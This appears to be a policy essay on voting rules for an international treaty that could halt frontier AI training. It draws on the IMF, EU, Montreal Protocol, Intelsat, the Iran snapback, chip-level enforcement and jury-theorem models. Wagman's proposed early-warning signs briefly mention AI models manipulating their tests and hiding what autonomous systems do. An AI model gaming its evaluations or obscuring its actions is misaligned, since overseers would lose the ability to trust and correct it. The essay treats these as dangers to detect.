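The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial crisis. Each of its 191 members pays in a quota that broadly reflects the size of its economy, and the quotas largely determine the votes. Day-to-day decisions, such as approving a loan, need half the votes, but major policy decisions need 85 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), the United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes and can therefore block a major decision alone. No other member can, and Japan and China, the next largest, could not block one even together, since they hold about 6.5 and 6.4 per cent of the quotas.

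The American veto depends on a margin of about one and a half percentage points. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that the United States has let its share fall over the years to make room for new members, while protecting its veto.

A member with a blocking share can also block a decision by doing nothing. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 per cent increase in every quota, to take effect once members with 85 per cent of the quotas had consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), 132 members had consented, but they held only 72.78 per cent. The United States had not consented. The Biden and Trump administrations had both asked Congress for the necessary law, but Congress had not passed it. IMF staff proposed moving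 the deadline to May 2026. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) took up the question again that month. If a halt needed 85 per cent of all votes, a government with a blocking share could privately favour the halt and still block it by failing to get authority from its own legislature in time.

### Rules that count the votes twice

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws. The Council's *Qualified majority* sets out two tests that most proposals must pass. At least 55 per cent of the states (15) must vote in favour, and those states must contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. The state test stops a few populous countries from deciding for everyone, and the population test stops many small countries from outvoting the large ones.

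Blocking a proposal in the EU also takes at least four states, so three cannot do it even if they have more than 35 per cent of the population. Large states get extra weight under this rule, but none has a veto.

The treaty text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, raises the required share of states to 72 per cent when a proposal does not come from the European Commission, the EU's executive, or from the EU's foreign policy chief. A similar rule would suit a halt treaty well, with a lower threshold when the technical body recommends a halt and a higher one when the council acts on its own. This would make it harder for a hostile majority to halt a rival without expert support, but it would also give governments more reason to fight over who runs the technical body.

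The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a closer precedent for a halt to AI training. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. If members try to reach consensus and fail, the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, requires two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority of the developing countries that qualify for easier terms under Article 5 and a majority of all the others. No single state can therefore block tighter limits, and neither group can impose them on the other. The decision normally takes effect six months after members receive notice.

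The protocol's original text required the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and those members had to account for at least half of all consumption of the chemicals. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced the consumption test with the two separate majorities, so heavy users lost an advantage and developing countries gained an equal say as a group.

The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, uses a double majority when its council cannot reach consensus. A proposal then needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of countries that have given 60 per cent of the contributions. This rule prevents a majority of recipients from taking control of donors' money, or a handful of donors from imposing projects on recipients.

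### How much power a vote carries

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In the council of the original European Economic Community, founded in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had 6 per cent of the votes but could never change the result on such a proposal, because its vote would matter only if the other states cast exactly 11 in favour, and they each had an even number of votes.

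The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures such differences. It starts from a list of every possible combination of members voting yes. In each combination that passes, a member is decisive if the proposal would fail without its vote. The index is a member's share of all the decisive votes:

Banzhaf index = (times this member is decisive) / (times all members are decisive, added together)

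Suppose a council has 100 votes. The United States has 50, China 20, the EU 10, and four other states 5 each. If a halt needs 51 votes, the United States needs the support of at least one other member to pass it, and the other six cannot pass it without the United States. The other six can vote in 64 different ways, and in 63 of them at least one votes yes, so the United States casts the decisive vote. Each other member is decisive in only one case, when the United States votes yes and the other five vote no. That makes 69 decisive votes in all, so the United States has 63/69 of the power and every other member has 1/69. China has no more power than the smallest state, and doubling its votes at the expense of the EU and the four smaller states would not change that.

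If the halt needs 85 votes, it requires both the United States and China, because the council has only 50 votes without the United States and 80 without China. Together the two have 70, so they need 15 more. The other five members can supply those votes in 20 ways. In 15 of them, the EU and at least one small state vote yes, and in the other five, at least three small states do so without the EU. The United States and China are each decisive in all 20 cases, the EU in ten and each of the four small states in four, which makes 66 decisive votes in total.

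The table adds two more rules for the same council, a two-thirds quota and the Global Environment Facility's double majority of 60 per cent. The second rule is applied here with votes in place of contributions.

| A halt needs | US | China | EU | Each small state | Can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 votes | 91% | 1% | 1% | 1% | US |
| 67 votes | 49% | 22% | 11% | 4% | US |
| 85 votes | 30% | 30% | 15% | 6% | US, China |
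| 5 of 7 members and 60 votes | 27% | 12% | 12% | 12% | US |

At a threshold of 67 votes, power happens to match the weights closely. Under the double 60 per cent rule, China is again no stronger than the smallest state, because the United States and any four partners always have at least 70 votes. So for every member except the United States, only the number of members in favour matters. Small states gain most from the double rule, and China would do better under the IMF's.

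The same rule can also work differently in a council of another size. If this council of seven copied the EU's rule in full, the four small states would meet the 55 per cent test by themselves. The United States, China and the EU could not block them, because the rule requires at least four opponents. The four small states, with 20 of the 100 votes between them, could then halt training in the other three. The EU's rule has no such effect among 27 members, since a proposal with only three opponents may have up to 24 supporters. A small council would have to let two or three members block a proposal.

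The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, although allies tend to vote together. If the EU and the four small states always did so, their 30 votes would give them a veto at a quota of 85. The index also combines the power to pass a proposal with the power to block one. The American share falls from 91 to 30 per cent as the quota rises from 51 to 85, but the United States can block a halt in both cases. At the higher quota, it can no longer get one passed with a single partner. A government that mainly fears having its own companies halted would give up very little by accepting that quota.

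### Intelsat and a project to build AGI

The most detailed proposal for weighted voting on AI is *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to manage the arrival of very advanced AI. The paper looks at how countries might jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as good as the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network.

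Members invested in Intelsat, but their votes depended on how much they were expected to use it, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members could receive no more than 17 per cent in total, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent. It could therefore block any decision, but to pass fourteen kinds of important decision it needed partners with 12.5 per cent of the votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree.

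For some of those decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so European countries could delay such a decision but not block it for good. A halt treaty could limit bargaining by lowering its requirement in the same way, but after a much shorter delay. In practice, most of Intelsat's decisions were unanimous.

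The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, and the founders promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. When that agreement took effect in 1973, it capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. China might likewise accept a small share in an AI council if the treaty set a date for revising that share. The United States would have less reason to agree if it expected its lead to grow.

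Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a plan based on this history, which it presents as a work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its details. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project. The United States would own 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that kept to the rules would share 10 per cent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could buy equity too, but only countries could vote.

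Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that make it work), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block one. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which would leave the smaller founders with much less protection.

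Neither version lists halting the project's own training as a major decision. Members would adopt a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy could set conditions under which training must stop. But unless it also specified who judges whether those conditions have been met, the question would presumably go to a simple majority, and the United States would decide it. As a physical safeguard, the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to take them over. The plan leaves open whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand could stop a training run that every other member supported.

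China could join later, but even if it bought the entire 23 per cent, it would be about ten percentage points short of blocking a major decision. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. The plan would therefore let a coalition control its own project, and perhaps pause it for a few months if the coalition had a large enough lead. A halt treaty between rivals would need to give China much more protection than this plan does.

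### What should the votes measure?

Computing power is the obvious basis for weighting votes, because the states that have it can build dangerous systems and a halt depends on their compliance. But these states would also lose the most from a halt, so weighting by computing power gives the greatest say to the governments with the strongest interest in denying a danger.

Computing power for AI is now distributed very unequally. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China about 15 per cent. If votes were allocated by those shares, the United States could pass or block a halt by itself under a two-thirds rule, and no other state's vote could change the result. Even under the IMF's 85 per cent threshold, China could not block a halt alone, because the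 United States and all the other states would together have exactly the 85 per cent required.

These shares can change within a year or two as companies build new data centres and governments tighten or relax controls on chip exports. They also depend on what negotiators choose to count. An American company's data centre in the Gulf could count towards the American share or the host country's. Intelsat's founders had a similar problem with telephone calls. They included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of traffic with places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

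Basing votes on computing power would also let governments gain influence by building more data centres, so a treaty meant to slow a race would reward the states that built fastest. But states would have some reason to declare their chips to inspectors, because they would lose votes by hiding them. That incentive would probably be too weak to stop a government planning to cheat, because a secret lead would be worth more than a few votes.

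The original Montreal Protocol also counted consumption of the controlled chemicals when members voted on cancelling a planned 50 per cent cut. Cancellation needed the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and those supporters had to account for at least two-thirds of total consumption (Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO, 1990). This gave heavy users extra power to keep the cut in place. If a halt treaty weighted votes by computing power only when lifting a halt, the United States could use its weight to keep everyone's training stopped but not to prevent a halt from starting. It might accept that if its main fear was that China would resume first.

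Weighting votes by population makes more sense if the danger is loss of control, which would threaten people everywhere, whether or not their country trains AI. But India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, and the United States has only about 4 per cent. An American government would be very unlikely to join a treaty that gave it so few votes on its own industry, unless population were only one of two tests a decision had to pass, as in the EU.

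Money is easier to count than computing power, and weighting votes by contributions makes sense for a fund, whose members are deciding how to spend those contributions. But the main sacrifice in a halt would be the work that companies and governments had to give up, which contributions to the inspection budget would not reflect. A rich state could also buy influence cheaply, because inspections would cost far less than the training they might stop.

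Negotiators could base votes on a mix of measures. Forethought would divide half of the 10 per cent reserved for cooperative countries equally among them and the other half by population. But any formula based on changing facts needs revising, and the states that would lose votes have to agree to the revision. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 report, while its votes at the IMF and World Bank lagged far behind. Many observers think frustration over this helped prompt China to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 per cent of the votes. That bank can work alongside the World Bank, but a rival AI body that allowed its members to keep training would defeat a halt.

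Requiring a separate majority in each group of states takes less precise measurement than weighting votes, because negotiators only have to decide which group each state belongs to. For a halt, the natural groups are states with frontier developers and all other states. If the first group contained only the United States and China, though, each would again have a veto. If it had five members, the other three could outvote them. The two powers would therefore each try to limit the group to states they trusted, and negotiators might find it harder to agree on whether a country such as France or South Korea belonged in it than on the voting threshold.

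## The case for a halt that stands unless states vote to lift it

Under a majority rule, a veto or weighted votes, states must gather enough support before training stops. A fourth position is reverse voting, under which a measure takes effect unless a vote stops it. An official or technical body would order a halt as soon as the danger appeared. Training would stop at once, and the states that wanted it to resume would have to find the votes. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, adopt a panel's report on a trade dispute unless all of them object, including the side that won.

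Supporters of this position expect governments to be divided and slow when evidence of danger first arrives. They therefore care more about what happens while states disagree than about how many votes a decision needs. For a council of fifteen in which every member votes, the effect of the default depends on the threshold:

| Votes needed to pass any motion | Supporters needed to start a halt | Supporters needed to keep a halt already in force |
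|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 |

With a simple majority, the default matters only if members abstain or stay away. It matters more as the threshold rises, and under unanimity one state could keep a halt in place, even though starting it would have taken all fifteen. Under reverse voting, the high thresholds that great powers want as protection against a halt would make a halt harder to lift.

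### Emergency powers in the 2025 drafts

MIRI's two drafts contain parts of this design, because both allow a pause in training without a vote first. The September draft's rules on training, set out in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, put no time limit on a pause, which lasts until the agency considers the training safe.

Where "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can make emergency changes for 30 days to the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, and the boundaries of restricted research.

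A pause lasts until officials end it, while an emergency change ends unless states continue it. A Director-General who expected to lose the council's vote might therefore order a pause instead, and a pause on a broad "class of training runs" could have the same effect as a lower limit. Negotiators would have to define that term narrowly, or the Director-General could easily avoid the council's 30-day check.

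The drafts differ on what happens when officials do nothing. Under the September draft, a run that a state has reported in advance may go ahead if the agency has not replied after 30 days. The agency can extend this deadline any number of times, but a state can appeal excessive delays to the Director-General or the council. In the November draft, Scher and colleagues dropped the 30-day rule and required written approval from both inspectors. An overworked agency might let a dangerous run start under the September rule and delay a harmless one under the November rule.

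Neither draft sets a special threshold for lifting a pause. In the September version, Article III gives the council oversight of the technical staff, so a simple majority could presumably overrule a pause. In the November version, a single veto is enough to overrule one. Full reverse voting would protect a pause much more. The closest model for it comes from the Security Council's dealings with Iran.

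### How the snapback on Iran worked

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to bring the UN's sanctions back. The Security Council avoided this problem in Resolution 2231 by arranging to vote instead on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Sievers and Daws (2020) explain this "snapback" step by step in an online update to their book *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*.

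The process begins when a state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". Within 30 days the Council must vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits one in the first ten days, the Council's president has to, so opponents cannot stall by leaving the Council with nothing to vote on. If the draft fails, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

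A permanent member can veto this draft like any other, but since the draft would continue the relief, a veto restores the sanctions. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". The draft also fails if it gets fewer than the usual nine votes.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months to allow more time for talks, and the Council split the same way.

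Neither draft came close to the nine votes it needed, so both would have failed even without a veto. The default still decided the outcome, because Russia and China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions, even though the nine opponents of relief would have had just enough votes to pass it.

The losing side did not accept the result. United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes the Russian representative as saying, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran's foreign minister called the attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void". Russia had already argued that the European states were "chronic violators" of the deal with no grounds for using the mechanism, and China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018. Britain replied that the resolution required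 only a notification from a state in the deal that believed Iran was in serious breach.

The argument was still going on in mid-2026. At a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, Russia and China argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal was due to begin, and that the Council could no longer discuss the matter. Britain and France replied that the snapback had kept the resolution in force. The Council voted eleven to two, with two abstentions, to hold the discussion, which it could do only because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

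States had earlier disagreed over who could start the process. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger the snapback. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and so gave it a "fixed right" to do so. Most of the Council disagreed, and the sanctions did not return. A halt treaty would need to settle whether a state that had withdrawn or stopped admitting inspectors could still trigger a halt.

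Enforcement was another weak point. The snapback restored the sanctions automatically, but the panel of experts monitoring them still needed an ordinary resolution to continue. Russia and China vetoed that resolution on 17 September 2026, though eleven members supported it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Opponents of an AI halt could block inspections in the same way if the inspectors' mandate or budget needed regular approval. The halt would remain in force, but nobody would check whether states obeyed it. A treaty with reverse voting would therefore have to keep the inspectors in place by default too.

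The Council had adopted the snapback sanctions years earlier, so nobody had to negotiate their terms during the crisis. A halt treaty could easily do the same by listing in advance which kinds of training must stop. Once someone raised the alarm, permission to train would lapse unless the council voted to continue it. The three European states were not putting themselves under sanctions, but a state that triggered a halt on a whole class of training would also stop its own developers. That should discourage frivolous use by countries with a large AI industry, but not by countries without one.

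### Twelve hours to stop an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses reverse voting for a much smaller intrusion. Any member state that suspects another of breaking the convention can demand a challenge inspection of a site in that state's territory. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The Council can stop it only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. The two states involved cannot vote.

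Because the rule counts all members, abstaining or missing the meeting helps the inspection go ahead. If both the accuser and the accused sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the accused state needs 31 of them to stop the inspection. The council also reviews the request afterwards and can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs, which gives some protection against abuse.

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the convention's but drop its voting rule. Their council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently refuse an inspection of its own data centres. The September draft requires a majority of the council. Both rules are much weaker than the convention's, which a treaty could adopt for inspections even if states would not accept it for halts.

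The same rule would be harder to justify for a long halt. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more, so a mistaken one causes a few days' disruption and perhaps exposes some of the state's secrets. A pause of a few days while experts examined a model would be a similar imposition, but a year without frontier training would be a larger one. The convention also provides no evidence of how states behave under the rule, because no state requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

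### The mpox declaration

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an outbreak a "public health emergency of international concern" without a vote by states. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General decides after hearing from a committee of outside experts.

In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease that was spreading in dozens of countries where it had rarely appeared before. The experts met again on 21 July and could not agree. Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency. He told reporters that nine members had been against it and six in favour. By then countries had reported more than 16,000 cases, about five times as many as a month earlier. No Director-General had declared an emergency without the committee's support before.

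If the experts had decided by majority vote, there would have been no declaration. Tedros overruled the majority on a question of judgment. The experts had the same case numbers but disagreed about whether the outbreak met the legal definition of an emergency and whether a declaration would help. The members of an AI technical body could similarly agree on a model's test results but disagree about whether those results justified a halt.

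But after declaring an emergency, the WHO Director-General can issue only temporary recommendations, which governments may ignore and which expire after three months unless renewed. Governments may have given one person so much discretion because they did not have to obey. With Iran, the consequences were binding and expensive, but only a state could start the process. Neither precedent involves an official who can impose a large, binding burden on a great power that lasts until other states vote to remove it.

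### Chips that stop working without a renewal

A default in a treaty works only if governments obey it. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how to build a default into AI chips. Each chip would carry a second, tamper-resistant processor that checked every task against a set of rules. The rules could, for example, block the chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. The technology is still a proposal, and rival states would first need to agree on a design they could all trust.

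In the basic version, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, holds the cryptographic keys. A chip accepts new rules only if all of them have signed. Each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months, and a chip locks if it has no valid set. To prevent one approver from shutting down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the existing rules unchanged.

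Requiring unanimous approval makes it hard for one group of states to write rules against another. But Aarne and Petrie point out that it also means new restrictions can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. A larger group is likely to include an even more risk-tolerant member and will take longer to agree.

If chips' permission to run expired unless every approver signed a renewal, the most cautious approver could halt them by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider accepting this for chips used in AI research, reasoning that work with potentially existential consequences for humanity should need the consent of all the major powers. Other chips could keep running existing AI services under separate rules.

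Even the basic version lets cautious states force a halt. With five approvers, any three can in effect order one by refusing to extend the existing rules, because an extension takes three signatures. Without it, the rules expire within three months and every chip locks. A single state can still block a new restriction that the other four want, but it cannot keep training under the old rules if three of them refuse to extend those rules.

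Such a halt would be very crude, because it would also shut down ordinary AI services. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips whose rules have expired could fall back on a restrictive baseline instead of locking. The baseline would always allow small computations, and could allow most uses other than research and development. They compare it to a bill of rights. They expect it to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

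Aarne and Petrie also consider replacing the approvers with a vote in which new rules need *k* out of *n* votes. A state could then block a rule alone only if it held more than *n* − *k* votes, or at least 34 of 100 if the threshold is 67. States with fewer votes would have reason to worry that others might, for example, slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect each major state to bargain for enough votes to block new rules. A baseline would make it easier to accept being outvoted, though they doubt a major state would agree to lose frontier research indefinitely.

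If one signature were enough to extend the existing rules, a state could publicly sign a stricter set while secretly extending the old ones for a hidden data centre. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but it lets a smaller coalition withhold renewal and demand concessions, because blocking an extension no longer requires every approver to refuse. With three approvers, any two could threaten to lock the third's chips.

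### Brakes agreed in advance

Setting the conditions for a halt beforehand would leave less to the judgement of officials or approvers. Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the U.S. and China should stop trying to agree on how fast AI should advance and "negotiate when to brake". Wagman is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. She thinks the two governments are unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military uses of AI, but that both would lose if an AI system escaped human control.

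Under Wagman's plan, governments would agree on early warning signs. One is rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Others include more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual increases in computing power, and practices that make it harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing. If these signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that verification would be imperfect. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and to have serious enough consequences, that each government would see complying as in its interest.

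The advantage of this approach is that governments would commit before they knew whose model would trigger the halt. It would also give officials some political cover, since they would be applying a standard that states had already accepted. In a related proposal at the national level, Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, wants governments to give AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, with democratic accountability and trigger conditions defined in advance.

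The indicators differ greatly in how much judgement they require. Inspectors could compare computing power with an agreed number, but experts could dispute for weeks whether a model's attempts to manipulate its tests have become "increasingly sophisticated". Wagman's final test, whether danger is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, is close to the question that already divides people about a halt. A treaty could make the brake automatic for the measurable indicators and let the technical body order a short pause based on the others. Developers would then have a reason to stay just below the measurable limits, so the technical body would need the power to revise them.

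### Abuse and hesitation

Critics object that reverse voting would give enormous power to unelected officials. Supporters can reply that officials would decide only when a halt starts, and that states could always end it. But the officials would still have real power. If lifting a halt takes ten votes out of fifteen, the Director-General and any six states could keep training stopped against the wishes of the other nine, although those six could not have started a halt alone under the same threshold.

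The threat of dismissal would restrain a Director-General to some extent. Under the September draft, two-thirds of the council can recall the Director-General, so the states with enough votes to lift the halt could also remove the person who ordered it. Under the November draft, a recall needs the support of both the United States and China, so a Director-General who always sided with one of them would be safe.

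A halt could also outlast the danger because some states benefited from it. In the Iran case, for example, reverse voting made the sanctions easy to restore, but removing them now takes an ordinary resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. In an AI halt, a country that was behind might refuse to lift the halt until it had built more chip factories, and the leader might refuse in order to preserve its lead. Either could say it was only being careful, and the others would find this hard to disprove.

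A treaty could reduce this risk by making a halt harder to sustain over time. In a council of fifteen, an order might stand for the first month unless ten states voted to lift it, and for the next five months unless eight did. After that, it would lapse unless ten voted to renew it. Keeping the halt would therefore take six supporters at first, then eight, then ten. Officials could act quickly at the start, but a long halt would need broad agreement. However, states might stop voting for renewal while a real danger remained.

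With chips that enforce the rules, Aarne and Petrie worry about something worse than obstruction. A state might secretly find a way round the controls on its own chips and then refuse to sign renewals for everyone else's. They use a simple model of two rivals to examine when cheating would pay. Each rival values continued cooperation at 1 and winning an AI race at *W*. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and whoever cheats first wins it with probability *q*. Losing counts as 0, the same as catastrophe. Cooperation is stable if

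*W*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, cheating is worthwhile for a state only if it has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56 per cent chance is enough. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting than it is in the model.

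When inspectors detect cheating under an ordinary agreement, the other side can start training again at once, which keeps *q* fairly low. If the other side's chips are locked, it may lose time unlocking them while the cheater pulls ahead. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement relying on verification alone would probably be more stable than one enforced through chips, as long as it addressed the dangers that motivated it. This is a serious problem for the strictest form of reverse voting, because a halt that honest states cannot quickly leave gives a successful cheater more time.

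Officials may also be afraid to use the power. The WHO did not declare the West African Ebola outbreak an emergency until August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had reported it and when nearly 1,000 people had died. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking later called the delay unjustifiable. That declaration carried only recommendations, whereas the head of an AI agency would have to stop training at some of the world's most valuable companies, perhaps on the basis of a few worrying tests. After a false alarm, the agency could lose its funding and credibility.

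A stronger default could make this hesitation worse. If ten states had to agree before training could resume, a Director-General might wait for firmer evidence, knowing that a mistake might take months to correct. An order that expired after two weeks would be easier to give, and easier to defend if the model turned out to be safe.

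## How the voting threshold affects missed dangers and needless halts

A Director-General who waits for firmer evidence is less likely to order a needless halt but more likely to miss a danger. A high voting threshold has the same effect on a council's decisions. Voting theory can quantify both risks, but the results depend heavily on how good the members' judgment is and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

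### Fifteen members who are right 70 per cent of the time

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first result of this kind in 1785. His jury theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), concerns a group that chooses by majority between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that one member's error doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, larger groups are right more often, and a very large group is almost certain to be right.

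If each of *n* members is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them are right is

P(at least *k* right) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), added up from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. With three members who are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority is right 78 per cent of the time. With 15 such members, it is right 95 per cent of the time.

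Suppose each of 15 members votes to halt training with probability 0.7 when the danger is real and 0.3 when it is not. The last column of the table shows the results if two members always vote no, perhaps because their own companies would have to stop.

| Votes needed to halt | Real dangers halted | Halts when there is no danger | Real dangers halted if two members always vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
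| 8 | 95% | 5% | 83% |
| 10 | 72% | 0.4% | 42% |
| 12 | 30% | 0.01% | 6% |
| 15 | 0.5% | almost none | none |

Moving from a simple majority to two-thirds avoids nearly all the needless halts, but the council then misses 28 per cent of real dangers instead of 5 per cent. Unanimity is useless here even if every member is honest, because 15 fallible judges almost never all agree. (Under reverse voting, a high threshold would instead prolong needless halts.)

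The two committed opponents cause many more missed dangers under the two-thirds rule, because ten of the other 13 members must vote to halt. Committed supporters of a halt cause needless halts. If two states with no AI industry always voted yes, a simple majority would order a halt in 17 per cent of cases without danger, up from 5 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, that would fall to about 2 per cent, and members would still vote to halt in 83 per cent of cases with real danger. So the better threshold depends partly on which kind of biased member negotiators expect. Weighted voting makes bias more serious, since a biased member may hold far more than one-fifteenth of the votes.

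### The best threshold when one error is worse

Few people think the two errors are equally bad. Let *M* be the cost of a missed danger, *N* the cost of a needless halt, and *d* the probability of danger before anyone votes. If members vote honestly and independently, the council keeps its expected losses lowest by halting whenever the number of votes in favour, *k*, satisfies

(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(2*k* − *n*) ≥ (1 − *d*)*N* / (*dM*)

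The left side measures how strongly the vote indicates danger. The right side compares the expected loss from halting needlessly with the expected loss from carrying on. The best threshold is the smallest *k* that satisfies the inequality.

If the two errors are equally bad and danger is as likely as not, the right side is 1 and the council should need eight votes. The threshold rises if danger is less likely. A two-thirds rule is best when the errors are equally bad and the probability of danger is between about 1.4 and 7.3 per cent. The threshold falls if a missed danger is much worse than a needless halt. With a 1 per cent chance of danger, eight votes are enough if a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless halt, and five are enough if it is 10,000 times as bad.

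Someone who thinks that loss of control could end in extinction might therefore want a minority of the council to be able to start a halt. By the same reasoning, lifting that halt should take 11 votes, because training should stay stopped as long as five members see a danger. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases within a decade would put *N* much higher and might reasonably require a two-thirds vote to start a halt. Unanimity is hard to justify on these grounds. It is the best rule for this council only if the right side is above about 60,000, which means that if danger were as likely as not, a needless halt would have to be about 60,000 times as bad as a missed danger. The case for a veto has to rest on other grounds, such as whether great powers would join or comply.

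### Voting against one's own evidence

This assumes that members vote as their own evidence suggests. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* discusses what happens when they do not, using a criminal trial as its example. Requiring more votes to convict can sometimes make wrongful convictions more likely, even though it seems a sensible rule for anyone who agrees with the English jurist William Blackstone that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty.

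The economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer first showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In their model, each juror has some private evidence and wants the correct verdict. A juror who thinks carefully will ask when a single vote can change the outcome. If conviction must be unanimous, it can do so only when everyone else has voted to convict.

Suppose each of the 15 council members has a test result from its own national institute, and one member's test found no danger. That member's vote matters only if the other 14 all vote to halt. If they are voting on their own results, 14 tests have found danger, and the member should conclude that its own test is probably wrong and vote to halt. But if every member reasoned this way, nobody could infer the test results from the votes. So in equilibrium, members whose tests found no danger vote to halt some of the time, just often enough that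 none can do better by changing its vote.

If tests are right 70 per cent of the time, both errors are equally bad, and danger is as likely as not, a member with a reassuring result votes to halt 86 per cent of the time under a unanimity rule. The council then catches 52 per cent of real dangers and orders a halt in 21 per cent of harmless cases. Under a simple majority, where honest voting is an equilibrium, it catches 95 per cent of real dangers and orders a halt in 5 per cent of harmless cases. Under unanimity, a larger council can also order more needless halts than a smaller one. A council of three would order a halt in only 14 per cent of harmless cases.

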